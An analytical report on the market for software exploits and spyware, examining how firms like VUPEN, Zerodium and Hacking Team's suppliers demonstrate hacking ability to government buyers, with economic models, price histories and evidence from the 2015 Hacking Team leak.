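# Demonstrations of hacking ability as a way to sell to defense and security customers

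## What sellers of hacking ability show, and what a buyer can learn from it

Governments and companies buy the ability to break into computers from private firms, many of which win customers by demonstrating it. A seller may take over a phone in a customer's meeting room, win a hacking contest, publish flaws it has found, or report an AI model's score on a test. The buyer must then judge whether the product will work later, on targets the seller did not pick. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council think tank study that draws on about thirty interviews, describes a billion-dollar international industry that has developed over twenty years and is opaque even to its members.

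### The goods and the buyers

The smallest thing on sale is knowledge of a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner does not want. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Traders call either one a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw and so has had zero days to fix it. Current phones and business systems have several layers of protection, so attackers often need an exploit chain, which is several exploits used together to get past those layers. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that one exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time work. Some firms earn enough from one or two sales a year to stay in business.

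Firms package these parts in different ways. An exploit broker buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments. A spyware vendor sells governments a complete system for infecting and monitoring phones or computers, such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) also describes resellers, which bundle a vendor's product with training and technical support and often work from countries with light regulation. Other firms charge a flat annual fee for everything they find. AI developers, which are newer to the trade, offer models that can find vulnerabilities and in some cases write exploits for them. Some of these models are available only to customers the developer has vetted.

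Intelligence agencies and militaries buy hacking tools to spy on foreign targets or disrupt them, and police forces buy them to get into suspects' phones. Roberts and colleagues say many states turn to the open market partly because they have too few specialists of their own. The United States has sophisticated tools of its own but still buys more and more from contractors. Google, as cited by DeSombre Bernsen, attributed about half of the zero-days it caught attackers using in 2023 and 2024 to vendors with government customers. Security firms and ordinary companies also buy hacking tools, but mostly to find and fix flaws. This difference in purpose affects much of the pricing, because a spy can't use a flaw that a defender has fixed.

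Outsiders see little of this. Roberts and colleagues trace most public knowledge of the middlemen to hacked and leaked documents, investigative reporting and the occasional transparency scheme. The best-documented sellers therefore tend to be those that suffered a breach, a lawsuit or a scandal, and they may not be typical.

### Why a seller cannot simply show the goods

The economist Kenneth Arrow described this difficulty in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), calling it a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. Buyers do not know what information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Secure property rights would remove the problem, since someone who reads a patent still has to pay to use the invention. Where such rights are weak, Arrow expected buyers to use cruder rules, such as paying the average past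 value of that kind of information.

Exploits are an extreme case. Nobody patents a secret way into a phone, and a seller has little hope of enforcing a contract against a buyer in another country. An exploit can also lose its value in a day if the maker ships a fix or another researcher announces the same flaw. Charlie Miller, who had spent five years at the US National Security Agency and tried twice to sell exploits, described the practical problems in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007). A demonstration on the seller's computer proves little, because the seller could have altered the machine beforehand. A demonstration on the buyer's computer may give the exploit away, because the buyer can record what happens. Even a description can reveal too much. A buyer who learns that a flaw affects every version after a certain release can compare that release with the one before it and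 look for the flaw among the changes.

As a compromise, Miller suggested a meeting at which each side controls the part that the other might tamper with. The buyer brings the software on discs and installs it on the seller's computer while the seller watches. The seller then breaks into that computer over a cable and takes it home afterwards. Miller conceded that this was slow and expensive, and that a very skilled seller could still rig the hardware.

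Miller's own sales went very differently. In 2006 he offered US government agencies an exploit for a common Linux program. One organization offered $10,000. Another agreed to $80,000 so quickly that he thought he had asked for too little, but on condition that the exploit also worked on a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do. Miller handed it over so that the buyer could try to make it work. Two weeks later the buyer was still trying, and Miller, now nervous, posted a hash of the exploit to a public mailing list. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it would let him prove later that he had held the exploit on that date without revealing its contents. He then settled for $50,000 whether or not the exploit worked on that version. For a seller indifferent to risk, this made sense if he put his chance of ever collecting the $80,000 below about 63%, given that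 the exploit might fail the buyer's test or the buyer might keep it without paying.

Miller's second attempt failed outright. An acquaintance had found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint on January 20, 2007, and Miller guessed that a government might pay $50,000 for it and a company $20,000. Offers started at $5,000. He had agreed on $12,000 with a foreign security company, and was ready to send the exploit before being paid, when he learned that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on February 13. In The Register's *Zero-day sales not 'fair'* (2007), Miller blamed the slow search for a buyer and the difficulty of setting a price. He had almost no information about prices, and the estimates he could collect for a flaw in Internet Explorer implied a fair price anywhere between $5,000 and $250,000.

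Guo, Hata and Babar (2020) modeled these difficulties formally in *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits*. One seller offers one exploit, whose useful life runs from time 0 to time 1. Some buyers, called offenders, want to use the exploit. Others, called defenders, want to fix the flaw, and usually the only defender is the software's maker. Several offenders can own the exploit at once, but when a defender gets it, at time *t*, the flaw is fixed and every offender's copy becomes worthless. An offender who has held the exploit from the start gains whatever using it between 0 and *t* is worth to them, and a defender gains whatever being safe between *t* and 1 is worth to them.

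In the model, the seller can describe an exploit in full detail or only by what it achieves, such as remote control of a given kind of computer. A staged demonstration, in which the seller chooses the target and the conditions, in effect shows only what the exploit achieves. That is enough for a software maker, because every zero-day is by definition new to it, and makers already pay outside researchers for reports according to how severe a flaw is. But *Optimizing Affine Maximizer Auctions via Linear Programming* (2020), a companion paper by the same three researchers, explains that intelligence agencies typically have many exploits already and need the details to see whether a new one adds anything.

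The paper proposes giving all the offenders full details at the start and charging them to delay disclosure to the software's maker. The threat of disclosure gives offenders a reason to pay for details they have already seen, so it protects the seller as a patent would elsewhere. The paper's example is a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, with prices that are now old. Suppose an offender values the exploit at $150,000 over its whole life, and Google values a full lifetime of safety from it at $10,000. The seller's best scheme then keeps the flaw secret for 97.5% of its life and collects about $102,400 from the offender and $219 from Google.

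An agency seems unlikely to accept such terms. The scheme depends on every offender believing that the seller would really hand over a valuable secret for very little. It also assumes that buyers can never figure out how an exploit works from what it does, which is hard to reconcile with Miller's warning about descriptions. The threat itself is realistic enough. Miller recommended a version of it to researchers under the name "mutually assured destruction". If a buyer takes the exploit and does not pay, the researcher publishes the flaw, which makes the stolen copy worthless too.

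### Why buyers discount what they see

Even if a seller finds a way to show something without losing it, the buyer still faces good and bad products that look alike. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars to show how this can prevent trade. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they must offer one price for all of them. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average quality of those cars is 0.5, which makes the average car worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1. The same reasoning applies at every price, so no cars are sold.

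An agency that pays an average price for exploits runs the same risk. It attracts sellers whose code works one time in three and loses the team that spent eighteen months making its code work every time. Middlemen make this problem worse. A former official of the White House cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that an uninformed researcher may sell a good flaw for $100,000 and the final customer may pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. Customers know about the mark-ups but often do not know who made what they are buying.

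The problem is clearer in criminal markets. Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, argued from basic economics that the common picture of a mature, specialized underground trade made very little sense, given how much dishonesty and uncertainty the trade involved. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, found one Russian forum that did seem to work. Its administrators punished cheats, and most sellers used an escrow service, a third party that guarantees the exchange. Exploits also seemed to sell more often when the advertisement gave details. Nine of the advertisements he sampled gave the flaw's public catalogue number, and five of those showed signs of a sale, compared with one of the five that described nothing. The sample is tiny, and almost all the exploits in it used flaws that were already public, so sellers lost nothing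 by naming them. A zero-day has no catalogue number. The only one in the sample drew 44 replies but showed no sign of a sale.

Akerlof listed some institutions that keep honest trade going when buyers cannot judge quality, including brand names, licenses, and guarantees, which move the risk to the seller. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) asked when a seller's action can inform the buyer by itself. His condition is that the signal must cost capable sellers less than incapable ones. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones half that. If employers pay 2 to anyone with, say, one and a half units of schooling and 1 to everybody else, only the more productive workers gain from getting the schooling, so the employers' rule turns out to be right.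 If schooling cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

A rehearsed demonstration on a phone the seller has prepared comes close to that last case, because rehearsing takes a weak seller about as much effort as a strong one. A promise to refund the price is a better signal, since a weak seller expects to pay out more often. Revealing a real zero-day in public is costly for any firm, but much less so for one with twenty more in stock. A buyer might also go by reputation. Spence left it out of his model because job applicants come to market too rarely to build one. Firms that sell to governments come back year after year, so their reputations ought to count for more, although customers who keep their purchases secret can't easily warn each other.

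### Four abilities that one demonstration can blur

A buyer who sees someone else's messages appear on a screen may credit the seller with several abilities at once, though the evidence for each is different.

The most basic ability a seller can show is finding a flaw. Once the software's maker has issued a fix, the seller can point to it as good proof. But many flaws are useless to an attacker. Exploiting a flaw takes working code, and a single successful break-in is fair evidence that the seller has such code for the device and software version used in the demonstration.

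Exploiting a flaw reliably is a separate achievement and often an expensive one. DeSombre Bernsen's questions at this stage are whether the exploit works every time, whether it might alert the target, and whether it works on one version of the product or many. Answering them takes repeated testing, which gives the product's maker more time to find and fix the flaw. A buyer learns almost nothing about the success rate from one demonstration. An exploit that fails half the time still has an even chance of working on a single attempt, and a better chance if the seller can quietly restart the phone.

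The person or network that the customer wants to target may also be defended by newer software, a firewall, or people who watch for intruders. Miller's Linux exploit worked, but it fell short of what the buyer wanted because it did not work on the version that the buyer's targets ran. A cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing or testing attacks and defenses, can stand in for a defended target, but how well depends on what its builders included. Success on a range without active defenders is little evidence that an attacker could get past them.

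Most overstatement in this market can happen when a seller has one of these abilities and claims the next. Overstatement here means claiming more than the seller can deliver under the buyer's conditions, whether or not it is deliberate. For example, an engineer who has seen an exploit work on every phone in the office may sincerely tell a customer that it works on phones.

No demonstration can show that the buyer is the only one who has the flaw. DeSombre Bernsen writes that researchers increasingly discover the same flaw independently, because a few large companies make most of the world's software. If someone else turns out to have the flaw, the buyer has only the seller's word that it was found independently and not sold twice.

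AI models help sellers demonstrate hacking ability more than they help buyers judge it. A developer can publish a flaw that its model found, once the flaw is fixed, and still have the model to sell, so it can show far more than an exploit broker can. But the developer chooses which findings to publish, and a customer cannot learn from one impressive flaw how many attempts the model needed, how many false alarms it raised, or whether it could have used the flaw against a network with defenders.

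### How far a pass should move the buyer

A demonstration is weaker evidence the more often a bad product would also pass it. In a hypothetical example, a buyer starts by giving a seller a 30% chance of having a reliable product. Perhaps, in line with Arrow's thinking, the buyer bases this on earlier purchases of this kind, about three in ten of which worked out. Reliable products pass a staged demonstration 95% of the time, and weak ones still pass 60% of the time because the seller picks the phone, the network and the moment.

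Out of 1,000 such sellers, 300 have reliable products, and 285 of those pass the demonstration. The other 700 have weak products, and 420 of those pass. Of the 705 sellers who pass, 285 have reliable products, so a successful demonstration raises the chance that a seller's product is reliable from 30% to about 40%.

If the buyer instead runs its own test, on devices it bought and set up itself, and weak products pass only 5% of the time, the same 285 reliable products pass but only 35 weak ones do. The chance that a product that passes is reliable rises to about 89%.

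| Illustrative figures | Staged demonstration | Buyer's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable products that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Weak products that pass | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of a reliable product before the test | 30% | 30% |
| Chance after a pass | about 40% | about 89% |
| Chance after a failure | about 5% | about 2% |

Almost all of the difference comes from the second row. If the buyer's test were so hard that reliable products passed only 70% of the time, a pass would still raise the chance that the product is reliable to about 86%. Failures are informative in both columns, so a buyer should give a failed demonstration more weight than a successful one.

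A buyer learns less from repeated staged demonstrations than it might seem, because they are rarely independent trials. If a weak product passed once because of the prepared phone and network, it will probably pass again on the seventh day with the same setup. Even if the trials were independent, it would take seven passes in a row to give as much evidence as one pass of the buyer's own test.

Buyers can write the stricter test into the contract as an acceptance test, which checks the product against agreed targets before they pay in full. They can also rely on an independent evaluation by a body that neither sells nor buys the product. This comes close to the trusted third party that Miller thought the market needed but could not find in 2007. Good sellers have reason to want either test. If a reliable product is worth $1 million to the buyer and a weak one is worth nothing, passing the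 staged demonstration justifies a price of about $404,000, while passing the buyer's own test justifies about $891,000. To get the higher price, the seller has to let the exploit run on equipment that someone else controls and may be using to record it.

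## VUPEN and Zerodium: contests and price lists as advertising

VUPEN, a French security firm, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits for them and sold the exploits to governments. It advertised its work, unlike most firms in the trade. On May 9, 2011, it released a video in which it broke into a Windows computer through Google's Chrome browser. Chrome runs web pages inside a sandbox, a compartment that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer. Nobody had yet beaten the sandbox at Pwn2Own, an annual hacking contest. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2011), VUPEN claimed "a reliable way" to run its own code on any installation of Chrome. Chaouki Bekrar, the chief executive, said the exploit used two flaws, one to run code inside the sandbox and another to get out of it.

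### A video that Google could not check

Google's spokesman replied that the company could not verify the claim because VUPEN had shared no information. Bekrar confirmed this and said VUPEN gave its research only to government customers. The announcement, which Wanner quoted in *VUPEN Security pwns Google Chrome*, said the same, so anyone who read about the break-in also learned who could buy it. KrebsOnSecurity found it odd to brag about a flaw meant for offensive use, since targets might become more careful. But the targets had no fix to install and no details to look for, while any agency that wanted a way into Chrome now knew that VUPEN had one.

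Viewers of the video could not tell whether VUPEN had altered the computer beforehand or how many takes the company had recorded. Jeremiah Grossman of the consultancy WhiteHat Security described the flaw to KrebsOnSecurity as one "we can't really verify but probably exists".

Within two days, Google engineers were arguing that the flaw was in Flash, Adobe's plug-in for video and animation, and not in Chrome. Google had shipped Flash with Chrome for more than a year. Route Fifty's *Google passes the bug after zero-day Chrome hack* (2011) collected the exchange. Chris Evans of Google accepted that the break-in was real but said it was "not a Chrome pwn" (hackers' slang for a successful attack) if it needed Flash. His colleague Tavis Ormandy said VUPEN had misunderstood the sandbox and "only had a flash bug". Bekrar replied that they were "thinking like developers" and that the difference meant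 nothing to an attacker.

The Pwnie Awards, which hackers give each other for the best and worst work of the year, noted that Google's engineers suspected Flash because its sandbox in Chrome was much weaker than the one around web pages. Google's official position did not change, as Slashdot's *Google Engineers Deny Hack Exploited Chrome* pointed out.

Bekrar had a point that the flaw's location doesn't matter on the day of an attack. If the target runs ordinary Chrome with Flash included, the spy gets in either way. But the location affects how long an exploit will last, which a customer also needs to know. Google could block a whole family of Flash exploits by moving Flash into Chrome's stronger sandbox, and within a year it was working with Adobe to do so. An agency that thought it was buying a way out of Chrome's main sandbox could have badly overestimated how long the exploit would work.

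### Pwn2Own 2012

VUPEN returned to Chrome in March 2012, at the Pwn2Own contest at the CanSecWest security conference in Vancouver. TechCentral.ie's *Chrome succumbs to Pwn2Own contest hack* (2012) reported that VUPEN's team broke the browser about five minutes after the start. The team went on to win the $60,000 first prize. But Bekrar said that finding the flaws and writing the exploits had taken his team about six weeks. He chose Chrome to show that no software is unbreakable, according to l33tdawg (2012), in *Pwn2Own 2012*.

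The organizer was the Zero Day Initiative, a program of the computer company HP that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to software makers. Its rules required contestants to hand over the flaw that let them run code, but not the exploit that got them out of the browser's sandbox. VUPEN handed over the first and kept the second "for our customers", as Jos reported in *Google Chrome breached at Pwn2Own and Pwnium*. SiliconANGLE (2012) reported that VUPEN did the same with its attack on Microsoft's Internet Explorer 9, which had taken two researchers six weeks. The digital-rights group EFF relayed Bekrar's most quoted line about the Chrome exploit: "We wouldn't share this with Google for even $1 million."

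Google had already pulled out as a sponsor over this rule and set up a rival event, Pwnium, at the same conference. Google's *Pwnium* (2012) offered $60,000 for an exploit that used only flaws in Chrome, $40,000 for one that combined a Chrome flaw with others, and $20,000 for one that used no Chrome flaw. Entrants had to give Google the whole exploit, which had to be reliable, work on the latest versions and use previously unseen flaws. HP rejected Google's criticism. Aaron Portnoy, who ran its security research team, told Kerner (2012), in *Did Google Pwn Pwn2Own?*, that software makers always got full details of the vulnerabilities found at the contest, which seems inconsistent with what VUPEN kept to itself.

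The Zero Day Initiative had predicted that Google's top prize of $60,000 was far too little to draw out a full Chrome exploit. But two people claimed it, and Google updated Chrome less than 24 hours after each report, according to *Pwnium* (Evans and McCoy, 2012). One of the two was a Russian university student who had earned nearly $59,000 from Google's ordinary rewards for bug reports the year before. VUPEN, sitting a few feet from Google's table, did not enter. So the prize was high enough for some skilled individuals but not for a firm with customers waiting. Andy Greenberg of Forbes, as cited by EFF, put exploits for popular browsers at well over $100,000 each that month. VUPEN's customers paid about $100,000 a year just to subscribe, according to Gizmodo's *Which Government Spies Are Buying These Shameless Hackers' Secrets?*. VUPEN said it sold only to NATO governments and "NATO partners",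 a group that EFF noted included Belarus and Russia. It also supplied the Italian spyware vendor Hacking Team, which was dissatisfied with VUPEN.

### What a contest adds to a video

At a contest, the seller no longer controls the target. VUPEN had to break into a fully updated computer at a set time in front of judges, and could not discard failed attempts. The arrangement resembles the meeting Miller proposed in 2007. Under the Zero Day Initiative's 2026 browser rules, for example, a contestant serves the attack from their own laptop to a target on the contest's network.

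A contest also lets someone examine at least part of the exploit afterwards. In 2011 Google could only guess at what VUPEN had used. In 2012, 9to5Google recounted, Bekrar again avoided the question and told a reporter only that the flaw was in the "default installation" of Chrome. This time the organizers had the flaw, and about a week later Google could announce that it was in Flash. Bekrar's answer was accurate, since Flash came with Chrome, but it let readers credit VUPEN with more than it had shown.

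In his blog post *$60k is more than enough to encourage disclosure of full exploits* (scarybeastsecurity, 2012), Evans was scathing about what VUPEN had given up. Adobe had already fixed the flaw in the next version of Flash, so VUPEN had handed over "a doomed asset" and received $60,000 and a "marketing spree" in return. This was a bad deal for users, but the win still passed Spence's test for an informative signal. Entering took VUPEN six weeks and used up a flaw that would soon have been useless, while a firm that couldn't break Chrome could not have won however much it spent.

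The win was weak evidence of reliability, since VUPEN had picked its browser weeks ahead and needed to succeed only once. The judges saw that the sandbox escape worked but did not learn how, so no outsider could tell a customer how soon a routine update might break it.

For 2013 the organizers began requiring winners to hand over complete exploits, and the prize for breaking Chrome rose to $100,000. Bekrar's first reaction was that VUPEN would "probably not enter or we have to use some tricks" (Lemos, 2013, *Pwn2Own Hacking Contest Bounties Exceed $500,000*).

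### Zerodium advertises to both sides

In the summer of 2015, Bekrar founded Zerodium, which bought exploits from outside researchers instead of writing its own. An exploit broker needs both suppliers and customers, and Bekrar reached both with one announcement. On September 21, Zerodium offered $1 million each to up to three teams that could remotely take control of an iPhone or iPad running Apple's new iOS 9. Hackett (2015), in *Jailbreaks wanted*, called it the largest prize on record for an exploit of this sort and could not say whether it was a genuine contest or a publicity stunt. Zerodium's terms let it decline any submission for any reason.

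On November 2, two days after the deadline, Zerodium announced that one team had won. It did not name the team or say which of the two permitted browsers the exploit went through. SecurityWeek's *iOS 9.1 Jailbreak Earns Hackers $1 Million Bounty* quoted the security expert Graham Cluley, who began his assessment with "If what Zerodium says is true". In Schneier on Security's *$1M Bounty for iPhone Hack* (2015), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that he did not know whether to believe the announcement. He reasoned that startups like publicity, but that an exploit like this is surely worth more if nobody talks about it.

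Schneier's objection assumes that Zerodium wanted to maximize the value of this one exploit. Zerodium may have been willing to give up some of that value to become known. Governments that wanted access to iPhones learned from the announcement that Zerodium claimed to offer it, and researchers with iPhone exploits learned where to send them. But these benefits would also have made a false announcement attractive.

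Two weeks later, Zerodium published a full list of what it would pay, although Bekrar said that "the first rule of [the] 0days biz is to never discuss prices publicly" (Security Affairs, *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*). BetaNews' *Zerodium reveals price list for zero-day exploits* (2015) listed some of the prices: $5,000 for breaking into a website built with WordPress, up to $50,000 for Flash, up to $100,000 for remotely defeating an Android phone, and $500,000 for iOS. The list helped researchers in the position Miller had been in eight years earlier, with almost no prices to go by. By 2016 another broker, Exodus Intelligence, was also posting prices and a possible quarterly bonus for researchers who told nobody else, according to Fortune (2016).

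### What a posted price proves

A posted price is an offer, usually an "up to" offer with strict conditions, and it costs the broker nothing until somebody delivers. A dishonest broker can publish the same figure just as easily as an honest one, so a posted price by itself fails Spence's test. Outsiders had only a few numbers to check Zerodium's prices against. Bekrar told Hackett that the company was spending $400,000 to $600,000 a month on exploits, mostly for web browsers on Windows and for Android. At the November list prices, that would pay for about one iPhone exploit a month, or eight to twelve of the best Flash exploits. If his figure was right, Zerodium rarely bought the exploit at the top of its list. He would not discuss what customers paid.

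A reader of Schneier's blog made the best case for believing the $1 million payout, arguing that after so much publicity, failing to pay would ruin Zerodium's reputation. That risk gives a broker some reason to be honest, but only if a cheated researcher is willing to complain in public, and someone who has just tried to sell unnamed governments a secret way into iPhones may not be.

A recent case shows how easy it is to advertise prices for exploits. IRIS C2, which describes itself as a seller of offensive hacking capabilities in McLean, Virginia, has advertised possible million-dollar payouts, and its posted prices looked much like those of an established broker. It has gained more than 4,000 followers on X since January 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) found that two convicted felons run it, and that their recent ventures included fake intelligence companies and a lobbying business that they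 operated under assumed names. These findings do not prove that IRIS C2 has never bought an exploit.

Companies that buy flaws to fix them can offer better evidence. Google paid out more than $17 million through its reward programs in 2025, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a paper on the economics of finding and fixing flaws. Once a flaw is fixed, both Google and the researcher can talk about it. Apple (2025) went further by introducing "Target Flags", which let a researcher show objectively how far an exploit gets, and promised to pay for verified reports even before a fix is ready. A broker that resells flaws to spies cannot publish this sort of evidence without ruining what it sells.

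### Posted prices from 2015 to 2026

Even so, the posted prices have risen steeply. Zerodium dropped its iOS price back to $500,000 after the 2015 contest, then raised it to $1.5 million in September 2016, more than seven times Apple's own maximum at the time, The Hacker News (2016) reported. When Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, launched, it sent reporters a press release offering up to $3 million. Its 2019 list had the same top price, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit broker offers millions of dollars for iOS, Android zero-day exploits*. In 2024 it offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome.

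| Date | Source of the price | Top figure for an iPhone exploit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Greenberg's reporting, cited by EFF | $250,000 |
| September 2015 | Zerodium, limited-time bounty | $1 million |
| November 2015 | Zerodium, standing list | $500,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million |

The rows don't all describe the same product, since brokers set different conditions. Crowdfense's two lists make a fairer comparison, and its top iPhone price rose about 18% a year between them. Pesoli and colleagues attribute rising prices to better defenses, which make exploits harder and slower to build. Competition for attention may also have contributed.

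Price lists can also lag behind the market. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for phone exploits, far above its competitors' listed prices. SecurityWeek reported that its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said Zerodium and Crowdfense had not updated their public lists and were probably paying more than those lists suggested. He had an interest in making $20 million look normal, though Crowdfense's increase in its listed prices the next year fits what he said. If he was right, some of that increase reflected what Crowdfense was already paying.

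Less public information is available for 2025 and 2026. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026) surveyed public price lists early in 2026 and still listed Crowdfense's 2024 program, whose total budget of $30 million would buy four to six iPhone exploits at the advertised price. Trend Micro took its Chinese prices from the website of the Nvwa Project, which has since closed. ForkLog put Zerodium's top payout at about $2.5 million and wrote that it no longer looked attractive by the middle of the decade, because richer competitors had arrived and Apple and Google were issuing updates faster.

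Pwn2Own still pays much less than the brokers advertise. In 2026 it offers $175,000 for breaking Chrome and escaping its sandbox, about 6% of Crowdfense's posted maximum for the browser. Some contestants may enter anyway because they refuse to sell to spies or because, like VUPEN, they value the publicity. Others may have an exploit that can win once on stage but isn't reliable or stealthy enough to meet a broker's terms.

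## Hacking Team: what leaked emails show about testing, warranties and fraud

VUPEN and Zerodium advertised to strangers who could hardly check their claims, and private deals between buyers and sellers are usually even harder to see. But on July 5, 2015, hackers broke into Hacking Team, an Italian spyware vendor that VUPEN had supplied, and published about 400 gigabytes of its files. WikiLeaks put more than a million of the firm's emails online in searchable form, according to Fortune (2015). Hacking Team sold police forces and intelligence agencies Remote Control System, which infected phones and computers and copied their contents. It bought many of its exploits from outsiders, so the emails show the firm as both a buyer and a seller.

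EDRi's *Surveillance technology company Hacking Team hacked* (2015) noted that nobody had independently verified the files, but few experts doubted them. The files also contained exploits for flaws that the software makers did not know about, which are hard to forge. *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research* (Lemos, 2015) reported seven such flaws, four of them in Flash. The record leaves out phone calls and internal meetings, as Hacking Team pointed out to Human Rights Watch (2015), so a deal that seems to fade away in the emails may have continued elsewhere.

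In *Hacking Team*, written within three weeks of the leak, Tsyrklevich reconstructed the firm's dealings with more than a dozen exploit sellers. He found that the firm bought exploits much as companies buy other technology, with specifications, tests and warranties.

### Toropov's Flash exploits

Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, approached Hacking Team in October 2013. His first list had six exploits, three of them for Flash. He already had a public reputation that he could use to sell exploits secretly, because since 2011 he had reported dozens of flaws to the Zero Day Initiative and a similar program. The Zero Day Initiative had bought every flaw he submitted to it, according to The Register's *So you’ve got a zero-day* (2018).

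Hacking Team agreed to buy a Flash exploit for Windows and Mac computers from Toropov for $45,000, with payment due after three days of testing against the targets he had advertised. Toropov therefore bore the risk that the exploit would fail. He also faced the risk described by Arrow's paradox, since a buyer with a working copy could keep it and refuse to pay. The firm offered to fly him to Milan to watch the test, much as Miller had proposed in 2007, but Toropov let it run the test without him. If the firm had cheated him, he could have reported the flaw to Adobe, but he would then have lost his other sales of the same exploit. Hacking Team's need for more exploits probably protected him better, because the firm was short of good suppliers and had good reason to keep him.

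The firm paid $20,000 at the start, then $15,000 and $10,000 over the next two months, on condition that Adobe had not fixed the flaw in the meantime. The installments moved the risk of an early fix from the buyer to the seller. They also discouraged sellers from selling a flaw they knew was about to be fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that Adobe has a 5% chance each month of finding and fixing a sound flaw. The seller of such a flaw can expect to collect about $43,300 of the $45,000, so the warranty costs him about $1,700. A seller who secretly knows that a fix will arrive within the month loses $25,000. The warranty therefore costs a dishonest seller more than an honest one, which is Spence's condition for an informative signal. It would also have penalized the sale of a "doomed asset" like the Flash flaw that VUPEN handed over at Pwn2Own.

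The protection lasted only two months. After that Hacking Team carried the whole risk, but Adobe didn't fix the flaw until April 2015, so the exploit cost the firm roughly $2,600 for each month that it worked. The firm's staff were also happy with the quality, which they considered better than what they were used to from VUPEN.

| Date | Exploit | Price | Payments | What became of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
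| October 2013 | Toropov, Flash | $45,000 | $20,000, $15,000, $10,000 | Adobe fixed it in April 2015 |
| January 2014 | Toropov, Flash | $40,000 | $20,000, $10,000, $10,000 | Adobe learned of it from the leak |
| Mid-2014 | Netragard, Adobe Reader | $80,500 | Half, then two quarters, under the standard contract | Adobe fixed it in May 2015 |
| April 2015 | Toropov, Flash | $39,000 | 60%, 20%, 20% | Adobe fixed it within a month |
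| May 2015 | Toropov, Flash | Free replacement | None | Adobe learned of it from the leak |

Hacking Team worried that the second exploit was so similar to the first that one fix might disable both. Toropov answered that, in his experience, Adobe never looked for similar flaws. He was right, as Adobe fixed the first flaw in April 2015 but missed the second until the leak.

For the third sale, Toropov wanted the full price upfront and promised a replacement if Adobe fixed the flaw within two months. Such a promise protects a buyer less than installments do, since the seller already has the money and may have nothing as good to offer. Hacking Team was wary and kept the installments. Adobe fixed the flaw within a month, and Toropov supplied another exploit for free anyway. Without the replacement, Hacking Team would have paid $23,400 and had no usable exploit from the sale. The replacement probably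 cost Toropov little, because he could keep selling it to others.

All of these were non-exclusive sales. Toropov charged about three times as much for exclusive ones, and Tsyrklevich inferred from this that he often resold his work. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, took only 20% off a $105,000 Firefox exploit for a non-exclusive sale, perhaps because it expected fewer other customers. A non-exclusive buyer pays less but runs a greater risk that someone else's careless use will expose the flaw.

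### The version of Windows that the specification left out

Netragard, a US security consultancy that also brokered exploits, had a written contract that required buyers to pay in full after a month for exploits priced at $40,000 or less. For more expensive ones, the buyer paid half first and then made two payments of a quarter each, but stopped paying if the vulnerability was patched. The contract also barred the buyer from approaching Netragard's developers for a year after it expired, which protected Netragard from customers who wanted to bypass it.

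In June 2014 Hacking Team asked about an exploit for Adobe Reader, a PDF viewer. It bargained the price down from $100,000 to $80,500. During testing, it found the exploit did not work on the 64-bit edition of Windows 8.1, then the newest version. Netragard pointed out that the specification had never included Windows 8.1. The developer offered to add support for it for another $30,000, and Hacking Team apparently declined.

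The test let the buyer learn about the gap before using the exploit on anyone. But the seller had never promised to support this version, so under the specification the buyer had to bear the cost of adding it. Miller's government buyer had avoided this problem in 2006 by naming the version of Linux it needed.

The contract could not protect Netragard from selling to the wrong customer. Its program was meant only for buyers in the United States, but it knowingly sold to Hacking Team through an American middleman, Cicom. After the leak, Netragard said that it had sold the firm a single exploit as an exception to its normal policy, Threatpost reported. Netragard dated the exception to mid-2014, but Computing's *Murky trade in zero-day malware uncovered* quotes a March 2013 email in which Netragard called an offer of $50,000 to $70,000 for another exploit "a slap in the face". Adriel Desautels,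 Netragard's chief executive, told Lemos that he was angry when he saw the customer list and that "we could not rely on the contracts that we had". Netragard's *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down* said the breach had proved that the company could not vet new buyers well enough. Netragard closed the program but later restarted it.

### Suppliers that kept their best work for others

Hacking Team had bought exploits from VUPEN since at least 2009. Most were old, and they worked only on uncommon, outdated or very specific software. Hacking Team never received exploits like those that won VUPEN prizes at Pwn2Own, and it had to reassure customers who had heard about them and wanted the same. VUPEN said that a high-quality exploit cost about $100,000 and was not worth selling to Hacking Team's customers for $50,000. It also said it kept iPhone exploits for certain customers, presumably government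 agencies that paid more.

So VUPEN's contest wins were accurate evidence of its technical ability, but a poor guide to which exploits Hacking Team could buy from it. Hacking Team also believed that Gamma International, a rival spyware vendor, had a deal with VUPEN for a constantly restocked set of zero-days. Its chief technical officer accused VUPEN of deliberately giving up flaws after a set period to keep the market moving. Tsyrklevich reported this only as an allegation from a frustrated customer.

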